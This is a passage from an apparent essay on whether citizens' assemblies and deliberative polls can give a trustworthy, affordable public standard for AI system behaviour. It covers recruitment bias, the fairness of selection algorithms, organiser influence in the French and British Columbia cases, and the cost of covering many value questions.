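Suppose 60 per cent of the people who accept would support a proposal, and 50 per cent of those who refuse would. If 4 per cent accept, the error is 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 points. Raising acceptance to 23 per cent would take a great deal of effort and reduce the error only to 7.7 points. If the two groups had the same views, the error would be zero at any acceptance rate. The number of members does not affect this error.

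So evidence about the gap is important, but there is little of it. Most studies compare members with the general population, because people who turn down an assembly seldom fill in a questionnaire about it. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members of the Lisbon Citizens' Assembly, which set no quotas, more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education than other residents. British Columbia's assembly had too few non-voters and too many middle-aged and educated people. Its members also seem to have been less satisfied with the existing electoral system than the public was, though they may have become dissatisfied while studying it.

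Spada and Peixoto cite a study by the political scientist Vincent Jacquet, one of the few on people who refuse to join a mini-public. Some were absorbed in their private lives or had other plans for the meeting dates. Some disliked public meetings or doubted they had anything to contribute. Others felt alienated from politics or expected the mini-public to change nothing.

Whether these reasons matter depends on the question. A clash of dates probably has little to do with someone's opinion of a tram line. But the people who cannot leave home for a weekend include those who look after a parent with dementia, and their absence matters when the question is whether an AI assistant should tell an elderly user's family that the user's memory is failing. Someone who believes that technology companies will ignore the public is also likely to throw the letter away, so her distrust will be missing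 from a discussion of how far to trust those companies' products.

Payment, child care and better letters may bring some of these people in. Compulsion would not fully solve the problem. Spada and Peixoto point out that even compulsory jury service in the United States produces juries that are disproportionately white, older and educated. Organisers can at least measure the problem by inviting people who have already answered a survey, as Meta's forum on chatbots did. They can then compare the earlier answers of those who accepted and those who declined. This comparison leaves out people who also refuse surveys, and they may be the most different.

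### From volunteers to members

Quotas make the final group resemble the population, but they conflict with the other ideal of sortition, that everyone should have an equal chance of being chosen. Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers are graduates, but only 30 per cent of the public are. An assembly of 20 then needs 6 graduates and 14 non-graduates, so each of the 60 graduates has a 10 per cent chance of a place and each of the 40 non-graduates has a 35 per cent chance. No method of drawing names can equalise these chances while keeping the quota.

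With six or seven overlapping quotas, however, a poor method can make the chances much more unequal than they need to be. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined the software that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had been using. The software picked members one at a time and avoided anyone whose selection seemed likely to break a quota later. In one real case, 312 people volunteered for 35 places, so the average chance of selection was 11.2 per cent, but the unluckiest volunteer's chance was at most 0.32 per cent. People with several over-represented traits, such as being both a graduate and from an over-represented age group, tended to have the lowest chances.

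Their replacement, Leximin, draws a whole panel instead of one person at a time. It builds a list of panels that all meet the quotas and gives each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It keeps adding panels to the list and recalculating until no further panel would improve the result, then draws one panel by lot using the final probabilities. In the case with 312 volunteers, the lowest chance rose to 6.7 per cent. Leximin is conventional optimisation software and adds no opinions or arguments, so a deliberation that excludes chatbots and language models can still use it.

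Leximin has its own weakness, which is that its list contains only a tiny fraction of the panels that would meet the quotas, as de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition*. To test how this affects traits without a quota, they removed one quota, such as the one for age, reran the selection, and checked how often the panel still met the removed quota. In many cases it never did, because no panel on the list met it.

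Their alternative, MaxEntropy, gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. The effect is the same as drawing names from a hat and starting again until all the quotas are met, but repeated drawing would take far too long in practice. MaxEntropy succeeded in 78 of 86 real lotteries and was more likely to get the missing trait right, but it treats individuals less equally. Where they could compare the methods, the least favoured volunteer had an average chance of 3.4 per cent with MaxEntropy and 8.0 per cent with Leximin. A combined version aims for Leximin's individual chances while drawing from far more panels, but it is slower and worked for only 48 of the lotteries.

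The better method depends on the purpose. An assembly that makes decisions for others gives its members some power, so each volunteer has a strong claim to a fair chance of being selected. For a standard used for validation, it matters more that the panel roughly matches the population on traits without quotas. This favours MaxEntropy or the combined version, though neither can select people who never volunteered.

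### Balanced on religion, unbalanced on politics

Groups that match the population demographically can still differ from it in their opinions. Pow and Garry, in *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?*, compared two mini-publics in Northern Ireland. One was a 75-person citizens' assembly on social care for older people, held in 2018. The other was a one-day forum in 2019, where 49 people discussed whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland.

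| | Population | Social care assembly | Constitutional forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic background | 45.1% | 47.1% | 44.9% |
| Protestant background | 48.4% | 44.3% | 49.0% |
| Nationalist | 20.5% | 47.8% | 14.3% |
| Unionist | 26.5% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| Neither | 50.5% | 30.4% | 59.2% |

The social care assembly had the right share of Catholics but more than twice the right share of nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Nationalists are overwhelmingly Catholic, so an organiser might expect that getting the first share right would get the second roughly right. The excess of nationalists was 27 points, which chance would almost never produce in a group of that size. The members came from a polling company's online panel, and the Catholics who joined the panel or accepted the invitation were probably more political than other Catholics.

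The imbalance may have done little harm, since social care does not obviously divide nationalists from unionists. If the same people had discussed Irish unity, their verdict would have been an almost worthless measure of public opinion.

Organisers can set a quota for the relevant attitude. For two citizens' juries on health records in 2016, recruiters in Manchester asked applicants a national survey question about whether the benefits of sharing data outweigh the risks to privacy. In the survey, 52 per cent leaned towards sharing and 34 per cent against. The recruiters aimed for 7 to 11 jurors who leaned towards sharing and 5 to 7 who leaned against, and both juries met the target.

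Attitude quotas work only for attitudes that organisers think of in advance and for which they have reliable national figures. They also rely on honest answers, and someone who badly wants a place can claim to hold whichever view too few volunteers hold. Each added quota also reduces the number of possible panels.

### Would another group reach the same conclusion?

Even a perfectly selected group might be swayed by one eloquent member, or spend an afternoon on a point another group would have skipped. Spada and Peixoto therefore distinguish between how well a group's opinions match the public's at the start and how well its conclusion matches what the whole public would conclude after a similar process. A whole population can't go through a citizens' assembly, so the evidence has to come from repeating a mini-public with different people.

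The two Manchester juries are one of the best-documented attempts. The Health eResearch Centre's *Health Data on Trial* (2016) reports that the second jury met a week after the first and followed the same process. Tully's *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* reports that each jury had 17 members at the end of its three days. Both juries heard the same five witnesses and answered the same questions about whether the National Health Service should create linked, anonymised records for research and other uses, and who should have access to them.

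The two juries agreed on the main question. Of the 34 jurors, 33 supported creating the records, and 24 of those wanted patients to be able to opt out. They gave very similar reasons, above all that access should bring a public benefit. But the first jury favoured sharing more strongly, while the second was more cautious and wanted patients to have more control.

Some of the second jury's decisions were close. The Health eResearch Centre's *Jury 2 report* (2016) lists three kinds of user who should not have access: council staff planning care homes (8 votes), a company comparing deaths after surgery (7) and an insurer setting premiums (3). These appear to be votes for access, out of 17. If so, one more vote would have given the council planners a majority.

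Two groups of 17 drawn from an evenly split population can differ by as much as 34 percentage points through chance alone. The juries' different levels of caution are therefore no evidence that their discussions went differently, though a comparison this small might not reveal even a large effect of discussion. The near-unanimous support for creating the records is more informative, because an evenly divided population would rarely produce it twice.

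The organisers ran the second jury to "validate the outcomes" of the first, according to the Health eResearch Centre. It could do this only in part, because most jurors in both groups had answered an advertisement on a jobs website offering payment for three days. If people looking for work see medical privacy differently from other people, both juries shared that bias, and their agreement would not reveal it.

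British organisers have repeated the design several times since. Connected Health Cities, a programme for using health data in the north of England, put the same questions to 36 people on juries in Manchester and York. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* describes three juries with the same design, facilitators and witnesses. But these projects drew their juries from different places. Health Innovation Manchester lists one pandemic jury from across England, one from Greater Manchester and one from Sussex. This is a good way to include different regions, but a difference between such juries could come from the region, chance or the discussion. The four national deliberations in Meta's 2023 forum have the same limitation.

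A proper test would divide one large representative sample at random among many separate mini-publics. Spada and Peixoto knew of nobody who had done this. Organisers could, for example, recruit 1,000 people and assign them to ten deliberative polls of 100, with the same briefing and questionnaire but no contact between them.

The results would then show how much the discussions themselves add to the error. If final support for a proposal is around 50 per cent, chance alone would give the ten results a standard deviation of 5 points (√(0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.05). Suppose the observed standard deviation is 8 points. Variances add, so the part due to the events is √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2 points. A single poll of 100 would have a margin of error of about 16 points instead of 10.

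On the same figures, several small events can be better than one large one. If all 1,000 people attended a single event, its peculiarities would not average out, and the margin would still be about 12.6 points, assuming that large events vary as much as small ones. Averaging ten separate events would give a margin of about 5 points.

Averaging works only if every group answers the same questions. In an assembly like Snohomish County's, where members write their own proposals, each group would produce a different list. Researchers could check whether the same themes came up in most of the lists, or have each group vote on the others' proposals, but neither would give a simple average. Deliberative polls give every group the same questions, which is another reason to prefer them for a validating standard.

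### Reasons instead of percentages

Many scholars of deliberation would say that matching the population in exact proportion is the wrong standard for a mini-public. In their view, good deliberation needs every important perspective in the room, but one person is enough to argue for each. If 5 per cent of the public holds a view, a random group of 100 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one supporter, though it would give only a rough estimate of how many people hold that view.

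Spada and Peixoto think organisers should stop claiming that mini-publics represent the population, but they still defend random selection because it makes it hard for an organised minority to take over. Spada (2023), in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations*, gives the example of an online town hall under President Obama, where anyone could submit questions and vote on them. About 92,000 people posted questions, and seven of the ten most popular ones about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a group that supported it. If participants had been chosen by lottery, the campaigners could not have arranged to receive most of the invitations.

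Both replies are sound for some purposes. A developer who wants to know what an AI assistant should consider before telling a family about failing memory can learn a lot from 40 people, provided the group includes carers and people with early dementia. A lottery will not guarantee that, so organisers should recruit some of them directly. The Manchester juries offer some support for using a small group this way, since their reasons matched more closely than their readiness to share data did.

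But that result also shows the limit of the reply, because people can accept the same reasons and still disagree about how much weight each one deserves. A choice between telling the family and keeping quiet depends on those weights. A test of an AI system or a survey compares numbers, so it needs percentages.

Small groups can still contribute to such a test when the differences are large. Suppose a survey finds that 52 per cent of people favour telling the family. If 80 per cent of a 99-member assembly favour it at the end, chance cannot explain the gap, and a second assembly could show whether the discussion or the recruitment caused it. If only 58 per cent of the first assembly favour it, the gap may be due to chance.

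## How far do the organisers determine the result?

Even if a mini-public matched the population perfectly, its organisers could influence the result through the question they ask, the facts they supply and the way they count votes. Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, explains that whoever controls an agenda can shape a decision by keeping a problem out of the discussion, leaving out some possible solutions, or choosing a procedure that favours one solution. Organisers can do this without bad faith, since those who have a few weekends to cover climate policy have to leave something out.

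### The French climate convention

*“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports what about 30 researchers saw as members and organisers contested these choices at the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in April 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests against a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures. Its 150 members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, and the convention cost €6.7 million. The prime minister asked them how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to parliament, the government or a referendum.

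A governance committee ran the process. The prime minister nominated its two co-chairs, who appointed 13 others from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Convention members took turns in two more seats. Three guarantors checked that the process was impartial. A technical group of 19 experts and a legal group of six helped members turn their ideas into detailed measures.

| Matter | Who decided at first | What members changed |
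|---|---|---|
| Emissions target | Prime minister | Nothing |
| Subjects of the five working groups | Governance committee | Nothing |
| Debate on the carbon tax | Governance committee | They stopped it |
| Number of sessions | Organisers planned six | They obtained a seventh |
| Choice of experts | Mostly the governance committee | The committee met some of their requests |
| Voting rules | Governance committee | They complained, without success |
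| Referendum on the technical measures | Prime minister let members request one | They declined, though some organisers favoured it |

The convention's handling of the carbon tax shows how much power members had. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax to cut emissions. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion with economists, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failings. One cited a question in the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden plan to win support for the tax. The researchers later agreed that some of their questions could seem biased, and reworded them. The convention never reopened the debate, and in the last session 57 per cent of those who voted backed a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase.

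The organisers did not control this outcome, but it is poor evidence of considered judgement because a few members cut short a discussion that others might have wanted to finish.

The organisers' choice of topics prevailed on energy supply. They divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production, which left little room to discuss how France should generate its electricity. The convention therefore hardly discussed nuclear power. A developer who used its 149 proposals to learn what the French think about climate policy could wrongly conclude that they are indifferent to nuclear power.

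### Which options reach the table

In British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform, the dispute was over the size of the legislature. For *But Is It for Real?*, Lang (2007) observed almost every meeting and interviewed about a third of the members. Members were choosing between the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives, and a mixed system, which combines local representatives with others from party lists. The assembly's mandate did not specify whether they could recommend a larger legislature, but the staff told them to keep to the existing 79 seats.

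This made the mixed system less attractive. If 30 of the 79 seats had gone to party lists, 49 local districts would have remained, about 60 per cent larger on average. Two of the province's districts already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres each, and rural members cared strongly about having a representative who knew their area. Several members told Lang that the ruling had probably biased the process towards the single transferable vote.

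The staff also suggested designing the single transferable vote first, because it needed only about five decisions and the mixed system needed 15 or 16. Members finished the first design in a weekend and went home pleased. The next weekend they struggled with the mixed system and left parts of it unfinished. They then chose the single transferable vote by 123 votes to 31. A different order would have reversed the result only if it had changed at least 47 of the 154 votes, which seems unlikely. The limit on seats and the order of work could have had a larger effect together, but nobody ran a second assembly with no limit and a different order.

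Leaving out an option can reverse a result even when everyone votes sincerely. Suppose 100 people consider what the AI assistant should do when it notices signs that a user's memory is failing. Besides telling the family or keeping quiet, it could urge the user to see a doctor.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Tell the family | Urge a doctor's visit | Keep quiet |
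| 35 | Keep quiet | Urge a doctor's visit | Tell the family |
| 25 | Urge a doctor's visit | Tell the family | Keep quiet |

If the organisers offer only a choice between telling the family and staying silent, telling the family wins by 65 to 35. A company could then report that nearly two thirds of an informed public want its assistant to tell the family, even though 60 of the 100 people would rather it urged a visit to the doctor.

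### Briefings and experts

Briefings can favour one side through their vocabulary as well as their facts. In British Columbia, a lecture presented "stable government" as the greatest virtue of the existing electoral system. Members objected that a stable majority could also impose its will on voters between elections. Several small-group leaders dismissed this objection as semantic, but Lang thinks it was substantive. When the groups later listed their priorities, they all ranked strong majority government last.

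The British Columbia members had months to question the terms they were given. Participants in a deliberative poll have a weekend and a fixed questionnaire, so a slanted term in the briefing is more likely to go uncorrected.

Experts had more influence on the French convention. In a survey at the last session, 92 per cent of the 65 respondents named outside experts among the most important sources of their opinions, and 74 per cent named the technical group. Giraudet and colleagues found that the organisers did not always explain why they had invited a speaker, or distinguish scholars from advocates. Experts who disagreed usually spoke in turn and had no chance to challenge each other's evidence. Some advisers pushed for particular measures or dismissed others, and one of the committee's co-chairs spoke as an expert.

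The experts' influence varied by subject. The measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected expert opinion, while those on speed limits and the food industry departed from what most experts suggested. Members said the experts mostly helped them refine their ideas and seldom proposed new ones. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers' framing was significant but that the members remained fully responsible for the result.

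Both can be true, since people are responsible for what they choose from options that someone else wrote. For a validating standard, however, it matters more whether other options would have led to different choices, and observing a single convention cannot show that. People may also misremember where an idea came from. Landemore, who advocates citizens' assemblies, and Jean-Michel Fourniau, a member of the governance committee, co-wrote the study, so the observers were not entirely detached.

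### Facilitators

Two national experiments produced different results on how much a discussion's leader matters. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2011), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe to which the organisers had assigned leaders at random. On many questions, differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in what the meetings concluded. For example, if conclusions had a standard deviation of 12 points (a variance of 144), a third of the variance would be 48, so leaders alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points.

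Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no sign of such effects in Tanzania, where a representative sample of voters deliberated on how to use the revenue from newly discovered natural gas. The difference may arise because a leader can more easily sway what a meeting concludes than what each person reports separately. If so, private questionnaires protect a result from facilitators' influence as well as from conformity.

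Comparisons of this kind can detect only differences between facilitators, so they would miss the effect of organisers training every facilitator to steer groups away from conflict. The French facilitators consistently favoured consensus over interim votes. In British Columbia, groups had to report their top three preferences, and minority views dropped out of the reports. One member told Lang that the representation of women and Aboriginal people had been "pretty much in my opinion taboo subjects". No rule excluded these subjects, but a facilitator who values harmony may be slow to raise them again.

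### Votes and final wording

Even with all three options on the ballot, the organisers could get different winners from the same 100 people by changing the voting method. If each person votes for one option, telling the family wins with 40 votes. If people compare the options in pairs, urging a doctor's visit wins, by 60 to 40 against telling the family and by 65 to 35 against keeping quiet. Publishing everyone's full ranking would let readers see how much the result depends on the method.

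The French organisers grouped 150 measures into 44 blocks and asked members to vote on each block as a whole. Members learned the rules only a few hours before voting, and many wanted to vote on each measure separately. All but one block passed, nearly all with at least 85 per cent support. Giraudet and colleagues think the blocks raised approval, because nobody could reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block. The only block that failed, a proposal to cut the working week to 28 hours, contained a single measure. Members also trusted other groups' work, which helps explain why they approved so many measures they had not helped to write.

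These approval rates would therefore be a poor reference for any particular measure. An AI system's description of a measure as controversial might be right even if the block containing that measure had 95 per cent support.

Whether people vote in secret can also affect the result. In a field experiment in Mozambique, Borne (2023) compared secret ballots with shows of hands in decisions on local public investments. Secret ballots produced decisions closer to the interests of the wider population.

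Experts can also change a proposal when they write it up. Members of the French housing group complained that a 34-page draft contained fines and penalties they had not discussed, and the experts corrected it. The convention's lawyers then put the proposals into legal language, and members rejected five of the 95 legal texts. The right to reject the final wording is useful only if members have time to read it, and the report's 460 pages make that harder.

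### Could someone take over the process?

In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, Shapiro (2017) argues that people with strong preferences and plenty of money can easily hijack institutions designed for deliberation. Deliberation depends on good faith, which no rule can enforce. A jury that must be unanimous, for example, may give in to a stubborn member when everyone else wants to go home. Shapiro sees no clear reason for anyone to listen to a purely advisory body, but thinks a body with real power will attract people who want to exploit it. He would rather have two strong parties compete for votes.

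Shapiro is mostly concerned with legislatures and parties, but his argument applies even more strongly to organisers. They control a mini-public's agenda from the start, so they don't have to hijack it. Members may speak freely, treat each other as equals and go home satisfied without knowing which witness the organisers decided not to invite. Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton make a related point, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences: deliberation can increase inequalities of power even when the participants appear equal. Luskin and colleagues found that advantaged members do not routinely dominate small groups, but this doesn't rule out influence by organisers, because a slanted briefing would reach every group.

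Party competition has the same weakness, since party leaders decide which programmes voters can choose between. Organisers also do not always get what they want, as the French carbon tax debate shows. But few mini-publics have had enough power to be worth capturing. If regulators began to judge AI systems against the results of deliberations, companies would have far more to gain from influencing those deliberations, and the fairly good record so far would be a weaker guide to future ones.

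### Safeguards and their record

Evidence on safeguards comes mostly from single cases. In British Columbia, an all-party committee of the legislature had to approve the senior staff, and the premier told his own party's legislators to stay away. The citizens' assembly then chose an electoral system that many politicians disliked over the mixed system that several expert panels had recommended. This is good evidence that neither the government nor the experts dictated the result, though it doesn't rule out smaller influences from the staff.

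A balanced board works best when the opposing sides already exist, as political parties do. On a new question about AI, the people with most reason to object may not have organised yet. Supervisors can also take sides. The French guarantors were supposed to protect the members' independence, but they sometimes expressed personal views, including support for a referendum. The members still voted against putting their technical measures to a referendum.

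Published materials allow outsiders to look for a slant. In *Framing a Deliberation*, Barisione proposes doing this by examining both the information given to participants and the structure of the event. He also suggests giving participants rival ways of framing the issue. In France, however, the organisers kept group discussions and drafting confidential from the sixth session onwards, to protect members from outside pressure. Recording the discussions and releasing the recordings after the final vote would have kept lobbyists out while still letting researchers check how the experts behaved.

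Letting members choose witnesses helps when they know what is missing. British Columbia's members asked for information on demographics and falling voter turnout, and the staff brought in two experts. But members can't ask for an argument they have never heard of. Organisers could give members a list of the witnesses rejected, with reasons, and leave several places for members to fill.

Independent funding seems to matter less than what the commissioning body can do with the result. Governments paid for both assemblies, and neither assembly simply did what its government wanted. British Columbia's government had agreed in advance to put any recommended change to a referendum, so it could not quietly drop the proposal. Macron's promise was much vaguer. He rejected three of the convention's measures, and the government reworked others before sending them to parliament. In *Citizen’s Climate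 Convention*, Pech, who co-chaired the convention, and Pisani-Ferry (2020) warn that future conventions could become mere communication tools.

### When an AI company pays

A company that pays for a forum on its own products, as Meta did with chatbots, has a commercial interest in the question. It might ask how a companion chatbot should talk to teenagers without asking whether teenagers should have one. Participants could then deliberate well and still produce detailed advice that takes the product for granted.

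The company could also choose which results to publish. Suppose the public is evenly split on a feature and the company runs five separate forums of 100 people. Each has about an 18 per cent chance of showing at least 55 per cent support, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63 per cent. The company could publish that forum's result and withhold the others without changing any answers. A public register of forums, with the questions and the publication date fixed beforehand, would make this much harder.

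Expert witnesses are a harder problem, because many of the people who understand the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for access or money. Members can often recognise an obvious interest. When the head of Paris's airports told the French convention that his airports were a model of environmental responsibility, members were openly sceptical. They are less likely to notice that a university researcher relies on a company's computers. Witnesses should declare such ties, and organisers should separate questions of fact from questions of value. An engineer may be the best person to explain how often an assistant mistakes tiredness for dementia, but she has no special authority on whether it should tell the family when it suspects dementia. Carers, doctors and people with early dementia have at least as much to contribute to that question.

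Organisers can reduce the company's control by having it pay a fixed sum in advance to a separate body, which sets the question, chooses the witnesses and publishes the result. The company then doesn't write the agenda, but someone still has to. Someone would also have to write the agenda for the global assembly that Landemore and Tang want to keep independent of both companies and governments.

### Rival organisers

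No briefing is neutral, so organisers always have some influence on the result. A result can still count as organiser-neutral if it stays much the same when competent organisers with opposing interests run the deliberation, and researchers can test whether it does.

For the question about failing memory, they could recruit 1,200 people and divide them at random into three deliberative polls of 400. An industry group would write the briefing and choose the experts for the first poll, and a privacy group would do the same for the second. For the third, the two groups would work together and answer each other's arguments. Both groups would contribute questions and options to a single questionnaire, which all participants would answer in full, so neither group could remove an option it disliked.

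Suppose 62 per cent favour telling the family in the industry group's poll, 48 per cent in the privacy group's and 54 per cent in the joint one. If people deliberate in groups of ten with a within-group correlation of 0.05, each poll is about as precise as a poll of 276 independent people. The margin of error on the difference between two polls is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 276), or about 8 points. The 14-point gap between the industry and privacy groups' polls is too large to attribute to chance, so the choice of organiser mattered. The joint poll is the best single estimate because its participants heard both sides, but researchers should publish the other two results alongside it. An AI system that reported majority support for telling the family would not clearly be wrong.

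If all three polls instead came out between 70 and 74 per cent, the result would be much harder to dismiss as the organisers' work. A company that expected to lose could write an extreme briefing to widen the gap and make the method look unreliable. Independent fact-checkers could remove any false claims from the briefing, and the joint poll would still show what people thought after hearing the other side's reply.

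Agreement is informative only if the organisers really differ. Two AI companies may compete for customers and still both assume that an assistant should monitor its users' memory. Adding a third company would not expose that assumption, but an organisation of people with dementia might.

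## What would it cost to cover enough questions often enough?

Most safeguards that make a deliberation easier to trust also make it more expensive. Repeating a mini-public with different members doubles the cost, and holding it under three sets of organisers triples it. AI systems also encounter far more value questions than any government has put to an assembly, and some of the answers will be out of date within a few years.

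### What deliberations have cost

Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, reports that in cases up to October 2019, a citizens' assembly cost about €1.8 million on average and a citizens' jury €67,000. The cost data cover 72 processes, very few of them assemblies, so a single expensive assembly could raise the assembly average considerably. Česnulaitytė had no cost data for deliberative polls.

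Individual cases fill part of that gap. Participedia's *EuroPolis* (2014) puts the cost of a 2009 deliberative poll on immigration and climate change at €2.5 million. The poll brought 348 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union to Brussels for a weekend, with more than 150 interpreters. The National Issues Convention, an American poll in 1996, cost $3.5 million to $4 million, according to Participedia's *1996 United States National Issues Convention Deliberative Poll* (2016), which gives the expense as the reason it had not been repeated on that scale. America in One Room repeated it 23 years later.

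Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Citizens’ Convention in France 2022–2023* estimates that the French convention on the end of life cost about €5 million. Its members received a stipend, travel, accommodation, food and child care.

| Deliberation | Cost | Members | Days | Cost per member per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' assembly, to 2019 | €1.8 million | 90 | 18.8 | €1,080 |
| Average citizens' jury, to 2019 | €67,000 | 34 | 4.1 | €480 |
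| French end-of-life convention, 2022–23 | €5 million | 184 | 27 | €1,010 |
| EuroPolis, 2009 | €2.5 million | 348 | 3 | €2,390 |
| National Issues Convention, 1996 | $3.5–4 million | 459 | 3 | $2,540–2,900 |

These prices are not adjusted for inflation. The polls cost more per day partly because recruiting people costs as much for a weekend as for a year of meetings. EuroPolis interviewed 4,384 people to find its participants and a control group.

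Ireland's five assemblies since 2016 cost €6.8 million altogether, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). The first cost €2.05 million, or about €410,000 for each of its five topics: abortion, the ageing population, climate change, referendums and fixed-term parliaments. The four later assemblies each had one broad subject, such as drug use or gender equality, and cost €1.19 million on average, even though the figures for two leave out some staff pay.

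Local assemblies are cheaper, but their budgets can understate the full cost. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) reports that the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for one. Private money, help from other organisations and volunteered staff time brought its total value to nearly $500,000. In Britain, Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000, depending on the size of the group, how long it deliberates and how much of that happens online.

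### How many questions an AI rulebook raises

OpenAI's Model Spec gives an idea of how many questions a standard would have to cover. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, list twelve of its principles on which people with different values could plausibly disagree, including "Be empathetic", "Express uncertainty" and "Avoid overstepping". They released 986 contested prompts that illustrate these principles. Three assemblies like Ireland's first could cover the twelve principles, but covering the prompts would take nearly 200 assemblies.

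A verdict on each of twelve principles would settle little, because hardly anyone is against empathy or admitting uncertainty. People disagree about what to do when the two conflict, for example when a frightened patient asks a chatbot for reassurance that the evidence doesn't support. Twelve principles form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), and the two principles in each pair can conflict in many situations.

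Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts on a much larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in conversations with Claude, drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that no assistant could answer without favouring one value over the other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and an AI judge scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 distinct requests.

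The public wouldn't need to answer a separate question for each of those 70,000 scenarios. Many are variations on a theme, AI wrote all of them, and people might find some of them easy even though the models disagreed. The study is better evidence that a rulebook leaves a lot open to interpretation. Zhang and colleagues gave three AI judges the full Model Spec and asked whether OpenAI's models had followed it. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and they often disagreed because they read the same principle differently.

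Deliberations usually address one policy question. Česnulaitytė found that only twelve of nearly 300 processes addressed more than one. Deliberative polls cover more questions, but discussing dozens of proposals in one weekend leaves little time for each.

A practical question for deliberation is narrower than a principle but broader than a single prompt, such as how to weigh safety against privacy when an elderly user's memory is failing. A verdict on it, with the members' reasons, could guide an assistant's answers to hundreds of prompts. But someone has to decide which prompts the verdict applies to, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges' readings of a general rule can vary a lot.

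### How quickly answers go out of date

The results of deliberation also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues used only nine of the 47 proposals from the 2019 America in One Room in DeliberationBench about six years later, partly because the facts about immigration and other issues had changed.

If ageing explained all 38 omissions, half of the proposals would have expired about every two and a half years. (After six years, 0.5^(6 ÷ 2.5), or 19 per cent, would remain, and 9 out of 47 is 19 per cent.) The real rate may be slower, since a benchmark can leave out a proposal that is still usable. The next table shows what two possible rates would mean for an organiser who renews every answer at fixed intervals:

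| Half of answers expire in | New round every | Still usable, on average | Still usable just before the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 3 years | 68% | 44% |
| 2.5 years | 1 year | 87% | 76% |
| 5 years | 3 years | 82% | 66% |
| 5 years | 1 year | 93% | 87% |

Running rounds every year instead of every three years triples the cost. If answers age at the faster rate, it raises the average share that are usable from 68 to 87 per cent. That is poor value for most subjects, but may be worthwhile for questions about AI products, because a new feature can change what a question means. People who approved of a chatbot with a memory in 2023 may not have imagined one that could also send emails.

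Opinion can also change while the facts stay the same. OpenAI reports that many of the teams it funded to consult the public found that opinion changed often, even from day to day. Some of that change is probably ordinary noise in survey answers, which is not a reason to hold an assembly every week.

Organisers could save money by renewing answers only when there is a reason to. Each year they could ask the experts who checked the original briefing whether any important fact in it had changed. They could also put the opening questionnaire to a fresh sample of the public. If support for telling the family about failing memory rose from 52 per cent before the first deliberation to 61 per cent two years later, either AI systems or something else in the world would have changed people's minds. A change from either cause would justify a new deliberation.

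### A budget for Europe

Suppose the 27 countries of the European Union each deliberate on twelve topics every three years, at the price of Ireland's first assembly:

12 topics × 27 countries × €410,000 ≈ €133 million a round, or €44 million a year

AI developers could easily afford this. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. At that rate, €44 million would last less than four hours. The 2024 American election cycle also cost far more, nearly $16 billion by New America's estimate. The public bodies and charities that usually pay for deliberation have much less money, and taking it from developers brings back the problem of their influence over the agenda.

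The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions:

| Change | Per round | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | €133 million | €44 million |
| Each topic costs as much as one of Ireland's four later assemblies | €385 million | €128 million |
| Each topic costs as much as the average assembly to 2019 | €591 million | €197 million |
| Each topic costs as much as the average jury to 2019 | €22 million | €7 million |
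| Two separate groups consider each topic | €266 million | €89 million |
| A new round every year | €133 million | €133 million |
| All 66 pairs of principles instead of twelve topics | €731 million | €244 million |
| EU-wide polls at EuroPolis's price, with two topics each | €15 million | €5 million |

The original figure is optimistic. Ireland's first assembly was cheap per topic because one group of members, recruited once, considered all five topics. If that group happened to be unusually liberal, all five results would lean liberal. Separate groups would avoid this, but the cost per topic would then be closer to that of the later Irish assemblies. Prices have also risen since 2018.

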